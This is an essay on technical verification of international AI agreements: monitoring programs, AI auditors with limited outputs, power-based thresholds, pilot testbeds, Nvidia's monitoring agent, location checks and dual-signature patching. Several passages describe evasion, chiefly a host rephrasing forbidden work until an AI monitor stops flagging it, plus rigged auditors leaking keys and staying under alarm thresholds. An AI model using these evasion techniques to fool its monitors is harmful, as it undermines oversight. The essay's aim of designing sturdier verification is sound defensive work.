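The host has to know which uses of AI the agreement forbids, so at least the two governments must have the list of rules. The program that applies the rules is harder to publish. Deciding whether a conversation is part of a covert influence campaign, for example, takes judgement, and inspectors would probably use another AI model for it. A host that had the same model and instructions could rephrase forbidden work in private until the model no longer flagged it. If one rephrasing in 100 works, 300 attempts give the host a 95% chance of finding one.

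Hiding the program from the host creates a different risk, because the program reads the host's data and might leak it. Limiting the program's answers reduces this risk. In a design called Agentic Witnessing, which Cankaya cites, an AI auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a rigged auditor would need at least 128 answers to leak a 256-bit key and about 100 billion to leak a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights. A host might accept that risk for its models but not for its keys, which the auditor should never see.

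The program in Cankaya's design doesn't need to be secret, since the sealed room would run only code that both governments had signed. The design relies on keeping the evidence so that updated versions of the program can check it again. If a disguise fools the current version but each yearly update has a 40% chance of recognising it, inspectors have a 78% chance of catching it within three updates. This deters a host only if the host expects to care about exposure several years later.

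### Thresholds, samples and floor plans

A host can't obey a legal limit it doesn't know. The level at which an instrument raises an alarm is a separate number, and inspectors might want to hide it so that the host can't stay just below it.

Inspectors can catch a host that knows the alarm threshold by averaging many readings. Suppose honest power readings vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 5%, and the alarm sounds at 10% above it. A host whose forbidden work raises its power use by 4% will usually avoid the alarm on any one reading. But the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.5%, so a steady excess of 4% is eight standard deviations from the expected value, and inspectors would notice it. This assumes that the errors in different readings are independent. If the meter read 4% too high, averaging would not show whether the cause was the meter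 or the host.

Once the host has committed to its records, the choice of which ones to audit can be public, which would reassure a host that suspects the inspector of deliberately picking sensitive records. The two sides could make the choice together, using the same exchange of hashed random numbers that could have been used to choose Dual EC's $Q$. They would exchange the hashes before the host sends its commitments and reveal the numbers afterwards, so that the host couldn't prepare for the audit, the inspector couldn't target particular records, and anyone could check the list later.

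A floor plan shows where a site's power and cooling are most vulnerable. The inspector has to see part of the plan, as Norwegian inspectors found when their British hosts withheld details of a weapons building. Outside auditors don't need the plan of any real site, so the parties could publish a model layout and show only the inspector how each building differs from it.

### What the proposals ask for

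Most proposals for AI verification call for the two sides to inspect the equipment together. Few call for publishing it, so Bucknall and colleagues' suggestion of open-source tools with bounties is still unusual.

RAND's 2025 working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, asks for some hardware designs to be published. It describes six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. For the chips, it calls for "highly vetted, open-source" designs for the parts that check software at startup, protect data during use and resist tampering. Its summary describes the network taps as "mutually vetted", and two governments could do that vetting in private. Whistleblowers' names and intelligence methods can hardly be published. The paper's summary of open research problems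 leaves out the three layers that depend on people, partly because the research was unclassified.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed putting narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides had verified, where programs could check private data. They judged that governments couldn't yet verify limits on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their best practices include keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites and "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content". Tests on biological weapons that use a public program and secret questions would fit the second practice.

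IFP puts more weight on trying to break the tools than on publishing them. It proposes a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of AI chips and makes mock agreements with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, or that proved another team had broken one. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for ways around the methods in a pilot data centre. None of its six recommendations on verification technology is to publish the tools' code. IFP does suggest that American and Chinese officials start discussing which technologies they would use, and whether to audit each other directly or through a third party.

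The joint paper by Shih and colleagues sorts verification methods into three groups, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Its summary lists "mutually trusted R&D" as a separate topic. Joint laboratories could provide this just as well as published code, and the summary doesn't specify either. The proposals are therefore good evidence that experts want both sides to be able to inspect the tools, but weak evidence that they want the tools made public.

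### Two pilots and the code released so far

Amodo is one of two small companies building parts of such a system. Its pilot combines network taps with a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a method called DiFR, which reruns a model's answers and uses statistics to tell ordinary rounding differences from a false claim. Amodo also has projects on hashing packets, analysing power use and wiping memory. It has published technical notes on some of this work, but its description of the pilot doesn't mention releasing the code.

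The start-up Lucid Computing has promised to publish much more. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute's experts attack it using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance.

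Before testing starts, the parties agree on how to publish the results, "negative findings included". Lucid sells verification technology, so it would have a reason to withhold an unfavourable report. If it could decide what to publish after seeing the results, a favourable report would be weak evidence.

One target is to estimate computing work from power use to within 10%. That would be useful on 16 chips, but if inspectors of a 100,000-chip data centre relied on power alone and accepted errors of 10%, the host might hide as much work as 10,000 chips could do. Lucid therefore plans to combine several kinds of evidence. It also acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is not "treaty-grade".

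By the end of the 18-month project, Lucid Computing plans to release an open-source reference design, standard formats for job descriptions and signed receipts, its attack methods, and its vulnerability reports. Lucid also offers qualified researchers free access to a separate site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find, according to its *AI Infra Field Guide*.

For now, outsiders have little code to audit. Cankaya has published a proof-of-concept program that predicts rounding errors so that a small model's calculations can be repeated exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* contains a schematic design for a recording device, which engineers would still have to turn into a product. According to an Amodo status report cited by Lucid, attack tests on reruns have not started, and the installation of taps, the security of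 the rerun servers and physical security are not on track.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

The closest commercial case began with a dispute over chip smuggling. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued against adding any, citing the failure of the Clipper chip.

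That December, Nvidia announced optional software to help data-centre owners monitor their chips' power use, temperature and faults. An agent, a program on the owner's servers, sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia promised to publish the agent's code and repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Wccftech reported that the service could also show which country a chip was in.

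Nvidia has since made the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available and published the agent's code "for auditability". Customers can see what the agent collects by reading the code or saving a sample of the output on their own machines. Nvidia says the agent can't change a server's settings, and an auditor can check this claim in the code.

The published code doesn't resolve China's concern, which was about the chips. The agent checks the chips by remote attestation, which relies on a certificate from Nvidia and on another Nvidia service that compares the results with Nvidia's own reference values. A customer who suspected Nvidia of planting a backdoor would learn only that the chip was as Nvidia intended. The check also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It doesn't work on the H20 or the H200, because both belong to the older Hopper generation, and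 the H200 is a chip that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

Nvidia's software also would not stop smuggling, because a smuggler can decline to install it. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia tracks location through optional software, not hardware. The Chip Security Act would require location checks, but Congress had not yet passed it in August 2026, when IFP urged lawmakers to do so.

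The method behind one type of location check could safely be public. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A cheat who knows how the check works can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. Only the chip's key has to stay secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer near the server.

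The paper also suggests using export controls to test methods for later AI agreements, which would give engineers early practice with real chips. But the Chinese government associates location checks with American efforts to restrict its access to chips, so it might distrust a tool first used for export controls even if the code were public.

### Testing doubts without an evasion manual

Publishing tests of a verification system helps the public judge the system but may also teach people how to evade it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, acknowledges that research on verification "could serve as a guide for evaders".

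Daley worries as much about what happens if nobody tests the system credibly, because opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. He compares this with the debate over banning nuclear tests. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but the method's usefulness depended on the rock, the difficulty of digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties.

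Daley proposes testing such doubts "without publishing an evasion manual". Testers would agree beforehand on what kind of attacker to imitate, disclose who paid them, let an independent team repeat the work and report how uncertain the results were. Some tests could be public. For sensitive ones, a panel that has security clearance or is trusted by both parties would protect the methods and publish only its conclusions and their uncertainty ranges.

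Publishing a confidence interval with each miss rate would show legislators how informative a test was without revealing how any attack worked. If a panel tried 20 attacks and inspectors missed one, the miss rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 25%. If the panel tried 200 attacks and inspectors missed 10, the rate would still be 5%, but the larger test would narrow the interval to 2–9%. Neither interval would account for attacks the panel hadn't thought of.

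Critics can reply that a system with secret test methods requires the trust it was meant to replace. A government that doesn't believe its rival's engineers has little reason to believe a panel that keeps its methods secret. Daley accepts much of this, writing that "trust the inspector" is not a security architecture and that a panel can't create shared assurance if the parties distrust it.

Secrecy would also protect less than it seems to, because a rival government can rehearse attacks on its own replicas. Hiding the panel's methods mostly hinders smaller states, companies and individuals. The case for secrecy is strongest while a flaw remains unrepaired. After a repair, the panel could publish the attack so that outsiders could check its account. It could also publish a hash of its full report on the first day, as Anthropic does with its vulnerability reports. If engineers couldn't repair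 the flaw, the panel would at least have to say how much forbidden work the flaw might hide, because governments need to know this to judge the agreement.

Joint tests could begin before any agreement exists. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

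### Releasing the tool in stages

The parties could review the tool together in private, fix the flaws they find, publish the tool, and then keep a bounty open for as long as it is in use. Private review lets engineers remove flaws that are easy to find, including those that AI can find, before outsiders see them. ZUC, the Chinese mobile-phone cipher, went through similar stages before deployment, though without a permanent bounty.

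But private review also takes time that outsiders could have used. Suppose a tool has three flaws. During private review, the two governments' teams together have a 1.5% chance per day of finding each one. After publication, auditors have a 2% chance per day, and outside attackers have a 1% chance. The parties repair everything the auditors find before deployment:

| Schedule before deployment | Chance that auditors find all three flaws | Chance that an outside attacker knows of an unrepaired flaw at deployment |
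|---|---|---|
| 180 days public | 92% | 6% |
| 90 days private, then 90 public | 88% | 7% |
| 90 days private, then 180 public | 98% | 2% |
| 180 days private, never published | 82% | Close to zero |

In this example, private review is clearly worthwhile if it is added to the public review, but not if it replaces half of the public review. Never publishing the tool gives the best protection against outsiders at deployment, but it also leaves the most flaws for the host to exploit, since the host has the code in every case.

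The bounty has to grow as flaws become rarer. A researcher who expects to spend 1,000 hours on each flaw and wants $100 an hour needs a reward of about $100,000, plus something for the risk of finding nothing. Publishing the flaws found in the private stage, after repairing them, would help bounty hunters, who could see what kinds of mistakes the reviewers had caught and look for others.

### Patches that need two signatures

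A flaw that turns up after deployment is harder to deal with, because neither government will let the other change the tool alone. The parties could handle a repair like this:

1. Whoever finds the flaw sends it to a shared address, and both governments receive the report at the same time.
2. Engineers from one side write a patch and explain every change.
3. Both sides examine the patch, compile the new program separately and check that their hashes match.
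4. Each government signs the hash with its own key. The device accepts a program only if it carries both signatures, and it refuses older versions that the parties have withdrawn.
5. After installation, the parties publish the patch and a description of the flaw.

Checking two signatures is simple. Cankaya thinks a very small, well-secured computer could do it even when the program being checked is complicated. The governments might send urgent reports through the notification system for AI incidents that they proposed in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes that system as covering threats to national security.

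Steps 2 and 3 could take a long time. If writing a patch takes two weeks and two governments then need 30 days each to review it, the repair takes 74 days if they review it one after the other and 44 if they review it at the same time. An attacker with a 1% chance per day of finding the flaw would have a 52% chance of finding it within 74 days and a 36% chance within 44. Reviewing the patch at the same time is an easy improvement, and a small program would shorten both reviews.

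A government might also delay on purpose because the flaw helps it cheat. If both countries run the same program, the flaw exposes each to the other, so both have a reason to hurry, though perhaps not an equal one. The agreement would also need to specify what happens when a deadline passes without both signatures. Leaving the flawed program running or switching the device off would reward a cheat for stalling. A better default would be more frequent site visits until both governments sign, because the host would then lose some privacy by delaying.

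A neutral body could confirm that the flaw is real and start the countdown. Governments would find it harder to accept giving that body a deciding vote, since it could then join with one government to install software in the other's data centres. Either government should be free to stop relying on the device immediately, but neither should be able to use it to shut down the other's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

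Some parts may be better without updates. The fixed circuits in Cankaya's recording device would give a saboteur no update procedure to exploit, but repairing them would mean replacing hardware at every site. Inspectors also couldn't recover traffic that a flawed device failed to record, whereas they could correct a flawed screening program and run it again on the stored records. Auditors should therefore examine the recording device most thoroughly before anyone installs it, and the parties can plan to update the software in the sealed room more often.
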